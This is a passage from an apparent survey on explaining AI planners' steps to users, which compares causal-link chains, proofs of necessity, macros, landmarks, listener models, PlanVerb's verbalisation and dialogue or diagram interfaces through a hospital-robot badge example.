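*Why so? or Why no?* (2009), a paper on explaining the answers to database queries, gives a condition for joining two causal links. Joining them is safe if the first event can affect the last only through the middle one. The badge chain meets this condition at every stage. Taking the badge has one effect, which only the unlocking uses. Unlocking has one effect, which only taking the medicine uses. Only the delivery uses the medicine.

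The coke plan fails because serving affects "coke in fridge" in two ways, indirectly through the refill and directly by taking the coke out. A program that looks only at causal links will miss the direct effect, because links record only the facts a step supplies. To apply the condition, the program also has to check what each step makes false.

Another of Hitchcock's examples shows a gap in this condition. A terrorist is about to set off a bomb with his right hand when a dog bites it, so he presses the button with his left hand instead. The bite can affect the explosion only through the button press, but it doesn't cause the explosion, because it changes only which hand he uses. This problem doesn't arise if the middle event has only two possible values, as facts in classical planning do. Changing the first event then has to flip the middle one, and flipping the middle one changes the last.

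Halpern gives an exact condition for chains in which each event depends on the one before. The first event is a cause of the last, in the sense that the last would not have happened without it, if and only if some change to the first event leads to a value of the middle event and the two together lead to a different outcome. For a plan, this suggests a check that takes little computation. The program makes the same deletions as in the greedy test, but checks only whether the goal fact at the end of the chain still holds. If it does, the chain doesn't explain the early step.

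| Deleted step | Steps that become impossible | End of the chain | Still true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| serve coke | refill fridge | coke in fridge | yes |
| open door | close door | door closed | yes |
| take badge | unlock pharmacy, take medicine, deliver medicine | medicine delivered | no |

The program should therefore reject the first two summaries and can keep "the robot takes the badge so that it can deliver the medicine". It can leave any of the steps in between out of the explanation. The check takes a single simulation, whereas the demander test may have to search through many selections of steps. The check can't explain the apology, though, because there is no chain to check.

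It also handles cases where the same links do express a purpose. Suppose the goal is to have a fresh coke in the fridge, and the fridge holds an old one. The robot serves the old coke and puts in a fresh one. The links have the same pattern as before, but there would be no fresh coke if the robot hadn't served the old one, so it served the old coke partly to make room. The difference is that "coke in fridge" was true at the start of the original problem and "fresh coke in fridge" was not.

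The check can be too strict when two steps in a plan meet the same need. If the robot also picks up a spare badge, the medicine arrives even without the first one, so the program rejects a summary that many people would accept. Beckers and Vennekens' condition allows the summary, because leaving the first badge behind would not help deliver the medicine.

The check can also be too lenient. A chain runs from step 4, the drive from the kitchen to the ward, through the pharmacy to the delivery of the medicine. If the program deletes step 4, the robot is stuck in the kitchen and never delivers the medicine, so the explanation "the robot drives to the ward so that it can deliver the medicine" passes the check. But the robot could have driven straight to the pharmacy, as it does in the nine-step plan. Like the dog bite, the drive to the ward changes only how the robot gets there. The plan includes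 the detour so that lunch is early, and a program can discover this only by letting the planner choose another route.

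## Choosing and shortening the chain

Four chains start at step 4, the drive from the kitchen to the ward. One leads to the lunch and three lead to the medicine. A program that explains the step has to choose one chain and then decide how many of its links to mention.

### Counting the chains

Every chain from a step starts with one of that step's causal links and continues as a chain from the consumer. The number of chains from a step s is therefore the sum of the numbers for its consumers:

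C(goal) = 1,  C(s) = Σ C(consumer), over all causal links that start at s.

A program can begin at the last step and work backwards:

| Step | Consumers | Chains to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 10 deliver medicine | goal | 1 |
| 9 go to ward | 10 | 1 |
| 8 take medicine | 10 | 1 |
| 7 unlock pharmacy | 8 | 1 |
| 6 go to pharmacy | 7, 8, 9 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 |
| 5 deliver lunch | goal | 1 |
| 4 go to ward | 5, 6 | 1 + 3 = 4 |
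| 3 load lunch | 5 | 1 |
| 2 go to kitchen | 3, 4 | 1 + 4 = 5 |
| 1 take badge | 7 | 1 |

In other plans, the number of chains can double with each further step. Suppose the robot pushes a trolley through a row of rooms to the last one. Each push moves both the robot and the trolley into the next room, and the following push requires both to be there, so two links connect each push to the next. The last push has one chain to the goal, the one before it has two, and the first of ten has 2⁹ = 512. With thirty pushes, the first has over 500 million. The program can still count them easily, because it only adds up numbers it already has, but nobody could read them all. The chains all run through the same pushes and differ only in whether each link between pushes is about the robot or the trolley.

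One rule is to show the chain with the fewest links. For step 4 this gives the lunch, which is a good answer. For step 6, two chains tie at three links each. In one, the robot goes to the pharmacy so that it can take the medicine, and in the other, it goes there so that it can go to the ward. This last link is correct, since step 9 starts from the pharmacy, but it is a silly reason for going there because the robot was already in the ward.

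A program can also look for a later step that every chain passes through. All three chains from step 6 pass through step 10, so "the robot goes to the pharmacy in order to deliver the medicine" fits any of them. The chains from steps 2 and 4 share no such step, because they lead to two different goals.

### Explanations as proofs

Seegebarth, Müller and colleagues (2012), in *Making Hybrid Plans More Clear to Human Users*, treat an explanation as a proof that a step is necessary. Their program works with hybrid planners, which use causal links and also break abstract tasks, such as "send the picture", into smaller steps. A recipe for breaking up a task is called a method. Write Link(s, p, s′) for a causal link, and Part(s, m, s′) if the planner introduced s when it broke up the task s′ by the method m. Four rules then define when a step is necessary:

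1. Link(s, g, goal) ⇒ Nec(s)
2. Link(s, p, s′) ∧ Nec(s′) ⇒ Nec(s)
3. Part(s, m_top, top) ⇒ Nec(s)
4. Part(s, m, s′) ∧ Nec(s′) ⇒ Nec(s)

Under the first two rules, a step is necessary if it supplies a fact to the goal or to another necessary step. The third rule covers everything the problem required the planner to include, which Seegebarth and colleagues treat as parts of an imaginary task called "top". The fourth makes every part of a necessary task necessary.

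Their example is a plan for sending someone a picture from a smartphone. The user enters the photo album, selects a picture, presses "send by e-mail", chooses a recipient and presses "send". The first two steps belong to the abstract task "display the picture" and the other three to "send the picture". To explain why the user enters the album, the program builds this proof:

- Entering the album puts the phone in album mode, which selecting a picture requires (rule 2).
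- Selecting a picture supplies the selected picture that "send by e-mail" requires (rule 2).
- Pressing "send by e-mail" is part of sending the picture (rule 4).
- Sending the picture is in the problem statement (rule 3).

The program never gets stuck while building such a proof, because the planner added every step either as part of a task or to supply some fact. Whichever links the program follows, it always reaches the goal or the problem statement. The difficulty is choosing among so many proofs.

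Seegebarth and colleagues measured this on a plan from a larger model of the same kind, with over 130 types of task. The planner had broken up 21 abstract tasks to produce 26 steps that a person could carry out. For each of these 47 items, the program had two seconds on an ordinary desktop computer to find as many explanations as it could. It found between 1 and 8,147 per item, averaging 961. Just over half of the items had 58 explanations or fewer, and six had only one. The program ran out of time on ten items, including the one with 8,147, so their true numbers may be higher.

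Seegebarth and colleagues attribute the spread mainly to a step's position in the plan. An early step can have a long chain ahead of it, and each step in that chain may offer several ways to continue. The badge, with its single chain, is an exception. They suggest choosing among the explanations by length, the user's familiarity with the steps, the importance of those steps, and how abstract the wording is. They leave the question of which criteria matter to future user studies.

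### What "necessary" establishes

Seegebarth and colleagues call a step necessary if removing it would make the plan impossible to execute. They add that a different solution might omit the step, so it need not be a landmark.

The four rules prove less than this description suggests. If the robot takes two badges and the plan links the lock to the spare, rule 2 proves that taking the spare is necessary, although the first badge would also work. The description holds only if the plan's causal links are fixed, so that only the spare will do. The rules also prove that both useless steps of the door plan are necessary. Seegebarth and colleagues are right that their explanations are provably correct, but the explanations prove only that a step has a role in the plan. In effect, "necessary" here means that a chain leads from the step to the goal or to something the problem statement requires.

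Their program can also prove why one step comes before another, for example because the planner imposed that order to remove a threat. For the hospital robot, this would explain why the badge comes before the drive to the kitchen, as long as the planner recorded the threat. The badge chain would not supply this reason, however it was chosen or shortened.

### Lifting links to abstract tasks

Large plans can contain hundreds of steps, and an explanation at the lowest level may have dozens of links. Seegebarth and colleagues shorten it by "lifting" links to abstract tasks. If a step supplies a fact to part of a task, it also supplies that fact to the whole task, and a task supplies any fact that one of its parts supplies. In the smartphone plan, this gives a single link in which the task of displaying the picture supplies the selected picture to the task of sending it.

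A task is not supposed to require facts that it produces itself. Sending the picture doesn't require someone to have chosen a recipient beforehand, because choosing the recipient is part of sending. As printed, the rule for lifting lacks this exception, so it also yields a link from choosing the recipient to sending the picture, as if choosing came first.

To lift the links of the hospital plan, suppose a modeller defines three tasks: the lunch round (steps 2 to 5), opening the pharmacy (steps 1, 6 and 7) and bringing the medicine (steps 8 to 10). If the program drops links inside a task and merges duplicates, seven of the sixteen links remain. The badge's explanation becomes:

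- taking the badge is part of opening the pharmacy
- opening the pharmacy makes it possible to bring the medicine
- bringing the medicine achieves the goal.

This is short, but it omits the link from the badge to the lock, which is the one the nurse didn't know. The rules let a proof move between levels, so a better explanation can keep the link between steps 1 and 7 and then switch to tasks: "The robot takes the badge to unlock the pharmacy, which is part of opening it up to bring the medicine." The smartphone proof has the same shape, with two links between steps before it switches to the task.

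Tasks can also overlap in time. Opening the pharmacy starts at step 1, before the lunch round, but a lifted link runs from the lunch round to opening the pharmacy, because step 4 brings the robot to the ward and step 6 starts from there. A reader might take this link to mean that the robot finishes the lunch round before it starts on the pharmacy. Seegebarth and colleagues therefore infer from a link between two abstract tasks only that the first begins before the second ends.

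Facts can also need lifting. The goal of the smartphone plan is that the picture is attached to an e-mail and the e-mail has been sent. "We send the picture in order to have it attached to an e-mail" follows from the links but is not a sensible reason. The modeller can define a more abstract fact, "picture transferred", which holds if the picture went by e-mail, fax or multimedia message. The program can then answer that we send the picture in order to transfer it to someone, which Seegebarth and colleagues call plausible, "albeit trivial". Lifting depends on a person having written down useful tasks and facts. If the hospital's model included taking the badge under a task called "prepare for the round", the lifted answer would be that the robot takes the badge because it is preparing for the round.

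### Grouping steps into macros

A macro is a sequence of two or more actions that a planner treats as one. Macros can contain other macros, so a few lines can describe a very long plan. Bäckström and Jonsson (2012), in *Algorithms and Limits for Compact Plan Representations*, study how far such compression can go. One of their plans counts from 0 to 16 in binary with five actions, a₁ to a₅, where aᵢ switches on the i-th digit and switches off the lower ones. The plan has sixteen steps:

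a₁ a₂ a₁ a₃ a₁ a₂ a₁ a₄ a₁ a₂ a₁ a₃ a₁ a₂ a₁ a₅

With macros it takes four lines:

- M₂ = a₁ a₂ a₁
- M₃ = M₂ a₃ M₂
- M₄ = M₃ a₄ M₃
- plan = M₄ a₅

Each extra line doubles the length of the plan, so thirty lines describe over a billion steps. A program can find the step at any given position without writing out the whole plan. It computes the length of each macro, then at each level expands only the macro that contains that position.

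Macros don't always help, though. Bäckström and Jonsson prove that some solvable problems have no plan that macros can shorten to a size bounded by a fixed polynomial in the size of the problem. The proof assumes that the polynomial hierarchy does not collapse, a standard assumption that certain classes of hard problems are distinct.

In the hospital plan, the program can turn steps 2 to 5 into one macro, "lunch round". The macro requires the robot to be in the office, and it leaves the robot in the ward with the lunch delivered. The plan now has seven lines instead of ten, and only "lunch round" and "go to pharmacy" come between the badge and the lock. The badge chain has as many links as before, but the span of its first link falls from 5 to 2, so the nurse is more likely to see the connection herself. She no longer sees the details of the lunch, but they have nothing to do with the badge.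 The badge and the lock can't form a macro because a macro is an unbroken sequence and the lunch steps come between them.

Bäckström and Jonsson also propose replacing actions with labels for what they do. In one of their examples, a long plan alternates between many different counting actions and many different checking actions. Replacing these with labels gives "count, check, count, check", which a program can shorten to a loop. They suggest that this would help engineers understand very long traces, but leave open how a program should decide which actions share a function.

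The hospital plan has a pattern of this kind too. If we count unlocking the pharmacy as part of collecting the medicine, then after step 1 the robot twice goes somewhere, collects something, goes to the ward and delivers it. The plan becomes "take the badge, then do two pick-ups". This is easy to remember but bad for explaining the badge, because taking the badge is the only step that doesn't fit the pattern, and the label "collect" hides the unlocking step that uses it.

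### Naming only subgoals

Another way to shorten the chain is to mention the facts the robot has to achieve and leave out the steps that achieve them. The natural candidates are landmarks, the facts that hold at some point in every solution. Bäckström and Jonsson point out that deciding whether a fact is a landmark is PSPACE-complete, as hard as planning itself, so planners normally work with incomplete sets of landmarks. Landmarks can also be ordered, if one has to hold before another in every solution.

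All four facts in the badge chain are landmarks, and they always occur in the same order:

robot has badge → pharmacy unlocked → robot has medicine → medicine delivered

Keeping only landmarks therefore removes nothing from this chain, so the program still has to choose which ones to mention. It could say "The badge is for the medicine," which gives the goal but omits the lock, or "The badge is for unlocking the pharmacy," which gives the nearest subgoal and leaves the nurse to infer the medicine. Both are safe because the middle links in this chain can be skipped. But a nurse who hears only the first explanation won't know to suggest leaving the pharmacy open.

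The order is more useful for step 4. One chain led from the drive to the ward, through the pharmacy, to the medicine, and it passed the deletion check as a reason for the drive. "Robot in ward" and "robot at pharmacy" are both landmarks, but neither has to come first, since the nine-step plan reaches the pharmacy before the ward. If a program follows only links whose order holds in every solution, it drops this chain and keeps the one that leads to the lunch, which is the real reason for the drive.

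Subgoals also stay valid when the means of achieving them change. If there is a spare badge in the kitchen, taking the office badge is no longer a landmark, but having a badge still is. The explanation "the robot needs a badge to get into the pharmacy" is still true, although it no longer gives a reason for taking the office badge in particular.

### Leaving out what the listener can infer

The philosopher Paul Grice proposed a maxim of quantity, under which people in conversation expect one another to give as much information as the situation requires and no more. Young (1997), in *Less is more*, turned the maxim into a procedure for describing plans, because even a computer's simplest plans contain more detail than people normally include when describing one.

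The procedure needs a model of the listener. Young, in *Using Plan Reasoning in the Generation of Plan Descriptions*, assumes that a listener fills the gaps in an incomplete description much as a planner completes a partial plan. The model covers which plans the listener would prefer and how much searching she can do. Young (1999), in *Cooperative Plan Identification*, describes a program that generates candidate descriptions and tests them against such a model. A short description is good enough if the listener would complete it as intended.

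For the badge, the program might test these candidates in order of length:

| Description | What the listener has to fill in |
|---|---|
| The badge is for the medicine. | the pharmacy is locked, and a badge opens it |
| The badge is for unlocking the pharmacy. | the medicine is in the pharmacy |
| The badge is for unlocking the pharmacy, where the medicine is. | the robot then delivers it |

A nurse who works on the ward can complete the first description. A temporary worker who doesn't know about the lock would work out a way to fetch the medicine without the badge and wouldn't see what the badge is for, so the program has to move on to the second description. The method gives different people explanations of different lengths, which fixed rules about links or tasks don't do. But it depends on correct information about what each person knows. If the program wrongly assumes that the worker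 knows about the lock, it won't mention the lock, and he still won't understand why he needs the badge.

In Young's evaluation, people who followed the program's instructions made fewer errors and achieved a higher share of their goals than people who followed instructions produced in other ways. This is good evidence that the short descriptions were enough to act on, but weaker evidence that people understood the reasons for the steps, because a person can carry out "take the badge" perfectly without knowing what the badge is for.

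Real speakers follow the maxim less strictly than Grice's wording suggests. *Do speakers and listeners observe the Gricean Maxim of Quantity?* reports experiments in which people identifying something for a listener gave more detail than necessary almost a third of the time, and listeners judged these descriptions no worse than concise ones. If this carries over to plans, a program should mention the extra link when it is unclear what the listener knows.

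### Which link people choose

*Unifying inference and selection in causal attribution* (2026) divides explaining an event into two tasks, working out what happened and choosing which of the causes to mention. Extracting the causal links completes the first task if the action model is right. Psychologists have studied the second using chains of events that lead to some outcome.

In the first experiment in *Selecting explanations from causal chains* (Hilton, McClure and Sutton, 2010), people who read about a chain of physical events tended to pick a recent cause as the explanation. When the chain went back to a human action, they traced the outcome to that action instead of the recent cause. In the second experiment, people's preferences depended more on whether they thought a cause was enough to bring about the outcome than on how closely the two varied together.

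McClure, Hilton and Sutton (2007), in *Judgments of voluntary and physical causes in causal chains*, found the same preference for human actions in four experiments on chains with bad outcomes, such as a forest fire. How much a cause raised the probability of the outcome generally did not predict which cause people preferred. Their judgments of how far society could control each kind of cause accounted for the preference.

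These experiments were about what led to an outcome, while the nurse asks what a step will lead to. If the results also apply in that direction, they favour naming the step's nearest use, because taking the badge is almost enough to unlock the pharmacy once the robot is there but far from enough to deliver the medicine. They also suggest an answer that no causal link contains. Somebody locked the pharmacy, and people might find that person's decision a better explanation than anything the robot does, but a program that stops at the initial state can't mention that decision.

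The right choice also depends on the question. *When people explain difficult actions, is the causal question how or why?* (McClure, Hilton and colleagues, 2001) starts from earlier findings that the wording of a question affects whether people explain an action by its goal or by its preconditions. *A Conversational Model of Causal Explanation* (Hilton, 1991) argues more generally that the cause people mention depends on what they are comparing the event with and on the ordinary rules of conversation. For example, the same chain supplies the answer "for the medicine" to "Why does the robot take the badge?" and "with the badge" to "How will it get into the pharmacy?"

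### How people explain a worse plan

Contrastive questions call for a different kind of shortening. In *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans* (2026), Krarup, Coles and colleagues compare a plan with a second one that meets an extra demand from the user, and ask why the second is worse. A program can answer by dropping conditions from the problem until the two plans are equally good. The dropped conditions are then a cause of the difference. They call this abstraction, by which they mean making the problem less strict so that every old solution still works, not grouping steps into tasks.

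Two measures rate a candidate. Let π be the original plan and π_c the plan under the extra demand, and let π′ and π′_c be the corresponding plans once the program has dropped the condition. M is the cost of a plan and D the difference in cost between two plans. Then

convergence = 1 − D(π′, π′_c) / D(π, π_c),

perturbation = D(π, π′) / M(π).

Convergence is 1 if dropping the condition removes the whole difference. Perturbation is 0 if it leaves the cost of the original plan unchanged.

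The hospital robot, with lunch due by step 5, illustrates what the measures select. Suppose the nurse demands that the robot not take the badge until it has loaded the lunch.

| Condition dropped | Original plan | Plan under the nurse's demand | Convergence | Perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10 steps | 11 steps | – | – |
| unlocking requires a badge | 9 steps | 9 steps | 1 | 0.1 |
| taking the badge requires being in the office | 10 steps | 10 steps | 1 | 0 |

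Both conditions remove the difference, but only the second keeps the original plan the same length. "Because the badge is in the office" therefore scores better on the measures than "because the pharmacy needs a badge", and it is the correct answer to a question about timing.

Krarup and colleagues wanted to know whether people explain such differences in the same way. They recruited 20 people online and gave each four planning tasks, with two questions per task. In one task, a driver must take meat to a butcher and cereals to a grocer, and participants had to explain why the job takes longer with an unrefrigerated truck. The meat spoils after 21 minutes without refrigeration, so the driver has to go to the butcher first, which is a longer route. In three of the eight questions, the extra demand made the task impossible, so participants had no second plan to compare.

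Of the 160 answers, 123 gave a cause and 37 only described how the plans differed. The researchers matched 151 answers (94 per cent) to at least one condition that a program could drop. They counted 265 matches, mostly to preconditions (114) and to the time that actions take (101). Dropping the condition removed the whole difference in 60 per cent of the matches, and four-fifths of those also left the cost of the original plan unchanged. Another 48 matches were to conditions that made no difference. Most often, participants blamed the time needed to switch on and calibrate a second camera on a satellite, although the satellite could do this while doing something else.

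The 94 per cent figure shows that people mention relevant features of the problem, but not that they find them by imagining a simpler problem. The researchers counted a match whenever an answer mentioned a feature that they could remove from the model. One participant wrote only that the rover has to drive three times instead of two, and this counted as dropping the time that driving takes. The 160 answers also came from only 20 people, but the statistical tests treated the answers as independent.

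A firmer result is that, by the researchers' count, about 81 per cent of the identifiable content in the answers came from outside the two plans, such as from the task description or the participant's own reasoning about the task. An explanation that mentions only steps of the plan would leave most of this out.

Krarup and colleagues expected people to name a single cause, but only 71 of the 151 answers matched one condition, while 43 matched two and 37 matched three or more. They still recommend that programs give minimal explanations. Other evidence is mixed. In *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation* (2007), people preferred explanations with fewer causes when all else was equal. The Psychonomic Society's *Towards Understanding Real World Explanation* describes a study by Zemla and colleagues in which people rated real explanations of historical, medical, legal and social questions,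 and gave higher ratings to those that named several causes. For the badge, it makes sense to name two causes, one for its purpose and one for its timing.

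## Wording, dialogue and diagrams, and what users understood

Once a program has chosen the links that explain a step, it can present them to the user by writing them out as sentences, answering questions about them one at a time, or drawing them. Researchers have built systems of all three kinds, but few have checked whether users can say afterwards what an early step is for.

### Turning a plan into sentences

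In *PlanVerb* (2022), Canal, Krivić and colleagues describe a program that turns a planner's output into English. The modeller must add a tag to each action and fact, written as a comment, that lists a verb, a subject and any further phrases. For a robot's move, the verb can be "go", "travel" or "move", the subject is the robot, and the phrases name where it starts and ends. PlanVerb picks one of the synonyms at random and puts it in the right tense to describe a step before, during or after its execution. Phrases tagged with an exclamation mark stay even in the shortest version.

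Such a phrase could remind the nurse of the badge. If the badge is a parameter of the unlocking action, the modeller can tag the action with the required phrase "with the badge", and step 7 becomes "the robot unlocks the pharmacy with the badge". A nurse who remembers step 1 can then connect it to step 7 herself. But the modeller has to foresee which steps need a reminder.

PlanVerb also shortens plans by merging repeated actions. Three drives in a row, from A to B, B to C and C to D, become one drive from A to D through B and C. Three grasps in a row become one sentence that lists all three objects. This changes nothing in the hospital plan because no two drives are consecutive. The nine-step plan ends with two deliveries in a row, which PlanVerb could merge into "the robot delivers the lunch and the medicine".

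Users can adjust the text in four ways. They can choose how concrete it is (with or without coordinates and durations, for example), which part of the plan it covers, whether it includes every step or only the main ones, and how many reasons it gives. For the last setting, Canal and colleagues distinguish two kinds of reason. A later step is an immediate justification of an earlier one if the earlier step and every step in between supply something to the later one. If the earlier step supplies something to the later one but some step in between doesn't, the justification is deferred. There are five levels of explanation, each of which adds to the one before:

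| Level | What the text adds |
|---|---|
| E1 | no reasons, only the steps in order |
| E2 | immediate justifications |
| E3 | deferred justifications, if the step being justified achieves a goal |
| E4 | the goals that steps achieve |
| E5 | all deferred justifications |

### Where the badge link appears

By these definitions, eight of the twelve links between steps of the hospital plan are immediate and four are deferred. The badge link is deferred because steps 2 to 5 supply nothing to the lock. It can't appear at E3 or E4 either, since neither taking the badge nor unlocking the pharmacy achieves a goal. At E4, the text connects nine of the ten steps to another step or a goal. Step 1, the exception, reads only "The robot will take the badge."

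E5 should finally include the link, since it is described as including every deferred justification, but another rule may remove it. To keep sentences short, PlanVerb drops a deferred justification if the text already mentions the later step in a sentence shared with a neighbouring step. This applies to unlocking the pharmacy, which PlanVerb combines with the steps around it. The published rules make no exception for E5, so it is unclear whether the link would appear.

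Even if E5 includes the badge link, it may also include the other deferred links. In one of these, the robot goes to the pharmacy so that it can later go to the ward, the same silly reason that appeared among the chains for step 6. E5 also produced the longest texts when Canal and colleagues tried every combination of settings on a range of planning problems. Under these levels, distance is a reason to leave a link out, even though readers are most likely to miss distant links.

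The result changes if a second robot brings the lunch, because PlanVerb looks for justifications separately for each robot. The first robot's steps are now to take the badge, go to the pharmacy and unlock it, and unlocking depends on both earlier steps. The badge link is therefore immediate and appears at E2, even if the printed plan still has the four lunch steps in between.

The simplest way to learn about the badge is to ask. PlanVerb matches a typed question such as "Why did you take the badge?" to a step in the plan, prompts the user to choose if several steps match, and then gives all the deferred justifications and goals for that step. The answer might be "I took the badge, which will allow me to later unlock the pharmacy." This helps a nurse who is already puzzled, but not one who reads past step 1 without wondering about it.

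PlanVerb picks its connecting words at random from a fixed list. Some express purpose ("so"), while others only say that one step allows another. For the robot that serves the last coke, PlanVerb could turn a correct causal link into "I will serve the coke so I can refill the fridge", which wrongly presents refilling the fridge as the reason for serving the coke. To prevent this, PlanVerb would have to choose its connecting words using Lindner and Olz's distinction between enablers and demanders.

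### What 42 readers could answer

Canal and colleagues tested PlanVerb in an online survey of 42 people, of whom 57 per cent were unfamiliar with task planning and four were experts. Everyone read two descriptions of the same plan, in which two robots carry out tasks in an office. One description listed every step without reasons (E1). The other merged repeated actions and included reasons at level E4. To check whether order mattered, one group read the list first and the other read it second, and the two groups' results did not differ significantly.

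The participants answered multiple-choice questions about why certain actions were in the plan. They also rated the descriptions.

| Measure | Steps only (E1) | Merged, with reasons (E4) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | about half | over 80% |
| Best result on any one question | 61.90% | 97.62% |
| "Don't know" answers per question | 20–40% | at most 2.38% |
| Confidence in own answers (out of 7) | 4.11 | 5.67 |
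| Ease of answering (out of 5) | 2.45 | 4.02 |
| Speed of finding the reasons (out of 5) | 2.30 | 4.12 |
| Grammar (out of 5) | 4.19 | 4.17 |

The differences were statistically significant, except for grammar. This is the most direct evidence in this area that written causal explanations help people, because the study measured whether they correctly answered questions about the reasons for steps, not just their opinions.

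It is weaker evidence than the size of the difference suggests, though. The second description often stated the answer outright, so a participant could succeed by finding the right sentence. That is still useful, but it doesn't show that people could work out what the text left unsaid, such as what would happen if a step failed. The two descriptions also differed in length and merging as well as in reasons, so part of the benefit may come from the shorter list. E4 also leaves out links like the one from the badge to the lock, so the survey provides little evidence about steps of that kind.

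Some participants found the first description too detailed, and a few wanted a separate plan for each robot. Many asked for pictures. Canal and colleagues also report that participants saw a need for explanations that give the underlying reasons for actions as well as causal connections.

### The home-theatre assistant

PlanVerb explains a plan that a robot will carry out, whereas *Plan, Repair, Execute, Explain* (Bercher, Biundo and colleagues, 2014) describes an assistant for a person who has to do the work herself. She wants to connect a satellite receiver, a Blu-ray player, an amplifier and a television, and the amplifier's back panel is full of similar-looking ports. The assistant uses the PANDA planner to find a sequence of connections and presents them one by one on a screen and through speech.

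Steps in this task often have a distant purpose. In the model, the user can plug a cable into the next device only if the cable already carries a signal, so she has to work from the source towards the television and may plug in the first cable long before any picture appears. At any point, she can ask why a step was necessary. The explanation component then uses the rules of Seegebarth and colleagues to construct a proof from causal links and abstract tasks, and the dialogue component turns the proof into text.

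*User-Centered Planning* gives the sentence patterns. Each use of the causal rule becomes "This provides that (fact), needed to (later step)", and each use of the rule for abstract tasks becomes "Do this to (task)". The rules that lift a link from a step to a task produce no text, because Bercher and colleagues consider these inferences obvious. In their example, which explains a cable that carries sound into the amplifier, the formal proof applies rules six times, but the user reads only three sentences. These explain that the cable helps to connect the player to the amplifier, that this gives the amplifier the signal it needs for the connection to the television, and that this connection gives the television its sound.

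For the badge, the same patterns would give:

- Taking the badge provides that the robot has a badge, needed to unlock the pharmacy.
- This provides that the pharmacy is unlocked, needed to take the medicine.
- This provides that the robot has the medicine, needed to deliver it.
- This provides that the medicine is delivered, needed to achieve the goal.

The wording is clumsy, but unlike PlanVerb's sentences, it names the fact in each link as well as the steps. It also states no purpose, so even the link from serving the coke to refilling the fridge would produce a true sentence.

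Bercher and colleagues evaluated the home-theatre assistant and found that people received its support very well and that those with little technical knowledge benefited most. This finding is about the assistant as a whole, so it doesn't show how much the explanations contributed. The assistant also chose the cables, showed the ports and kept track of progress, and a person who doesn't know which cable to use would value that help even if she never asked "why?"

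The assistant can also prevent some questions by presenting steps in a sensible order. Bercher and colleagues propose three ways to choose an order when the plan leaves it partly open. The program can keep together steps that involve the same objects, belong to the same abstract task, or are connected by a causal link. The last method minimizes the distance between steps that produce a condition and the steps that need it.

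The hospital plan with a digital badge, which the robot can download anywhere, shows the effect of this. The spans of all twelve links between steps add up to 12 if the download comes first. If it comes just before the robot unlocks the pharmacy, the badge link has a span of 0, but the download separates the drive to the pharmacy from the three steps that depend on it, so the total is 10. The lowest total is 9, with the download just before the drive to the pharmacy. The nurse then reads "download badge, go to pharmacy, unlock pharmacy" and probably has no question. With a physical badge, the robot has no such choice, so the badge link still needs an explanation.

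### Questioning one premise at a time

In a dialogue, a user can point to the part of the chain she doesn't know, which the writer of an explanation would have to guess. Anna Collins, Daniele Magazzeni and Simon Parsons proposed basing such dialogues on argumentation, a branch of artificial intelligence that represents reasoning as arguments that can support or attack one another. Quratul-ain Mahesar and Parsons later developed argument schemes for explaining plans. An argument scheme is a standard pattern of premises and a conclusion, with critical questions for challenging it.

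A causal link fits this form well. One could write the scheme for an early step A like this: A makes the fact f true, a later step B requires f, no step in between undoes f, and the plan needs B, so A has a use in the plan. For the badge, each premise invites a different question:

| Premise | Critical question | Source of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| step 1 gives the robot a badge | Does the robot get a badge that way? | effects of step 1 |
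| step 7 requires a badge | Why does the robot need a badge for that? | preconditions of step 7 |
| the robot keeps the badge until then | Won't it have lost it by then? | effects of steps 2 to 6 |
| the plan needs step 7 | Why unlock the pharmacy at all? | next link, to taking the medicine |

The full badge chain has twelve premises of the first three kinds, three for each of its four links, and few people would want to read them all. A nurse who knows that the medicine is in the pharmacy but doesn't know that the door has a lock needs only one of them, and she can get it by asking one question. Unlike Young's method, the program doesn't have to model what she knows, because it can tell from her question.

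Dialogue also lets her object. She can ask whether the robot could get a badge somewhere else, a question that a plain causal chain doesn't address when there are two badges. To answer it, the program has to look for other actions that would make the same fact true, and the correct answer may be that either badge would do. A separate scheme can deal with timing, with the robot's departure from the office as one of its premises.

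The most valuable objection is one that the program can't answer. Suppose the nurse replies that the pharmacy is open on weekdays. The program's only evidence that the pharmacy is locked is the initial state, and the nurse has just found a mistake in it. Once that fact is corrected, the planner can leave out the steps involving the badge and the lock. A fluent paragraph about why the robot needs the badge would have made the mistake harder to notice, because the locked door would have been one detail among several.

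The method is more work for the user, however, because she has to notice that something is missing and put it into words, and each answer covers only one premise. Someone who doesn't suspect that a badge has anything to do with medicine may ask several questions before she learns about the lock.

### Drawing the chain

A diagram can show all the links at once and leave the reader to choose where to look. The badge chain looks like this, with "o" for the producer of each fact and "x" for its consumer:

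```
step               1   2   3   4   5   6   7   8   9   10  goal
robot has badge    o-----------------------x
pharmacy unlocked                          o---x
robot has medicine                             o-------x
medicine delivered                                     o---x
```

The long first bar shows that the robot has to keep the badge through the whole lunch round. The list of steps and the sentences don't show this directly. The reader doesn't have to remember step 1 when she gets to step 7, because the line connects them. She also doesn't have to check steps 2 to 6, because the bar means that none of them makes the robot lose the badge.

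Drawing all sixteen links would hide this bar among ten others that show only where the robot is. A practical tool therefore has to draw the chain for a step only when the user selects that step, or dim everything else. In 2022, Gabriel Cantareira, Gerard Canal and Rita Borgo built an interactive tool for robotics plans that organizes the display around the actors in the plan. PlanVerb also treats each robot separately, and this approach suits the survey participants who wanted one plan per robot. Grouping by actor helps less in the hospital plan, where one robot does everything and interrupts itself, so the display would have to separate the steps by delivery.

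A tool could also show the links that currently matter. Bercher and colleagues call a causal link active if its producer has already happened and its consumer hasn't. They use active links to monitor execution. If the robot loses its badge on the way to the ward, the badge link is active, so the program starts to repair the plan before the robot reaches a locked door. If the robot loses the badge after step 8, no link depends on it any more and the plan can continue.

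A list of active links could also replace the printed state after each step. The badge from step 1 would stay on the list until the robot unlocks the pharmacy. Bercher and colleagues don't propose showing active links to users, but doing so would take little extra work, since the monitor already has to track them.

Pictures can help people understand explanations of planning problems better than text does, but a picture of a problem differs from a picture of a causal chain. The nurse can see from a long bar that the badge and the lock are connected, but not whether the connection is a purpose or a side effect. The link from serving the coke to refilling the fridge would look just as convincing.

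### Answers that name an alternative

Explanations can be shorter if the program has information about what the user expected instead. Winikoff (2026) studies this in *Contrastive Explanations of BDI Agents* for belief–desire–intention agents, programs that act on beliefs and goals and choose among ready-made recipes for reaching each goal. The recipes form a tree in which some nodes require every branch below them and others require the agent to choose one.

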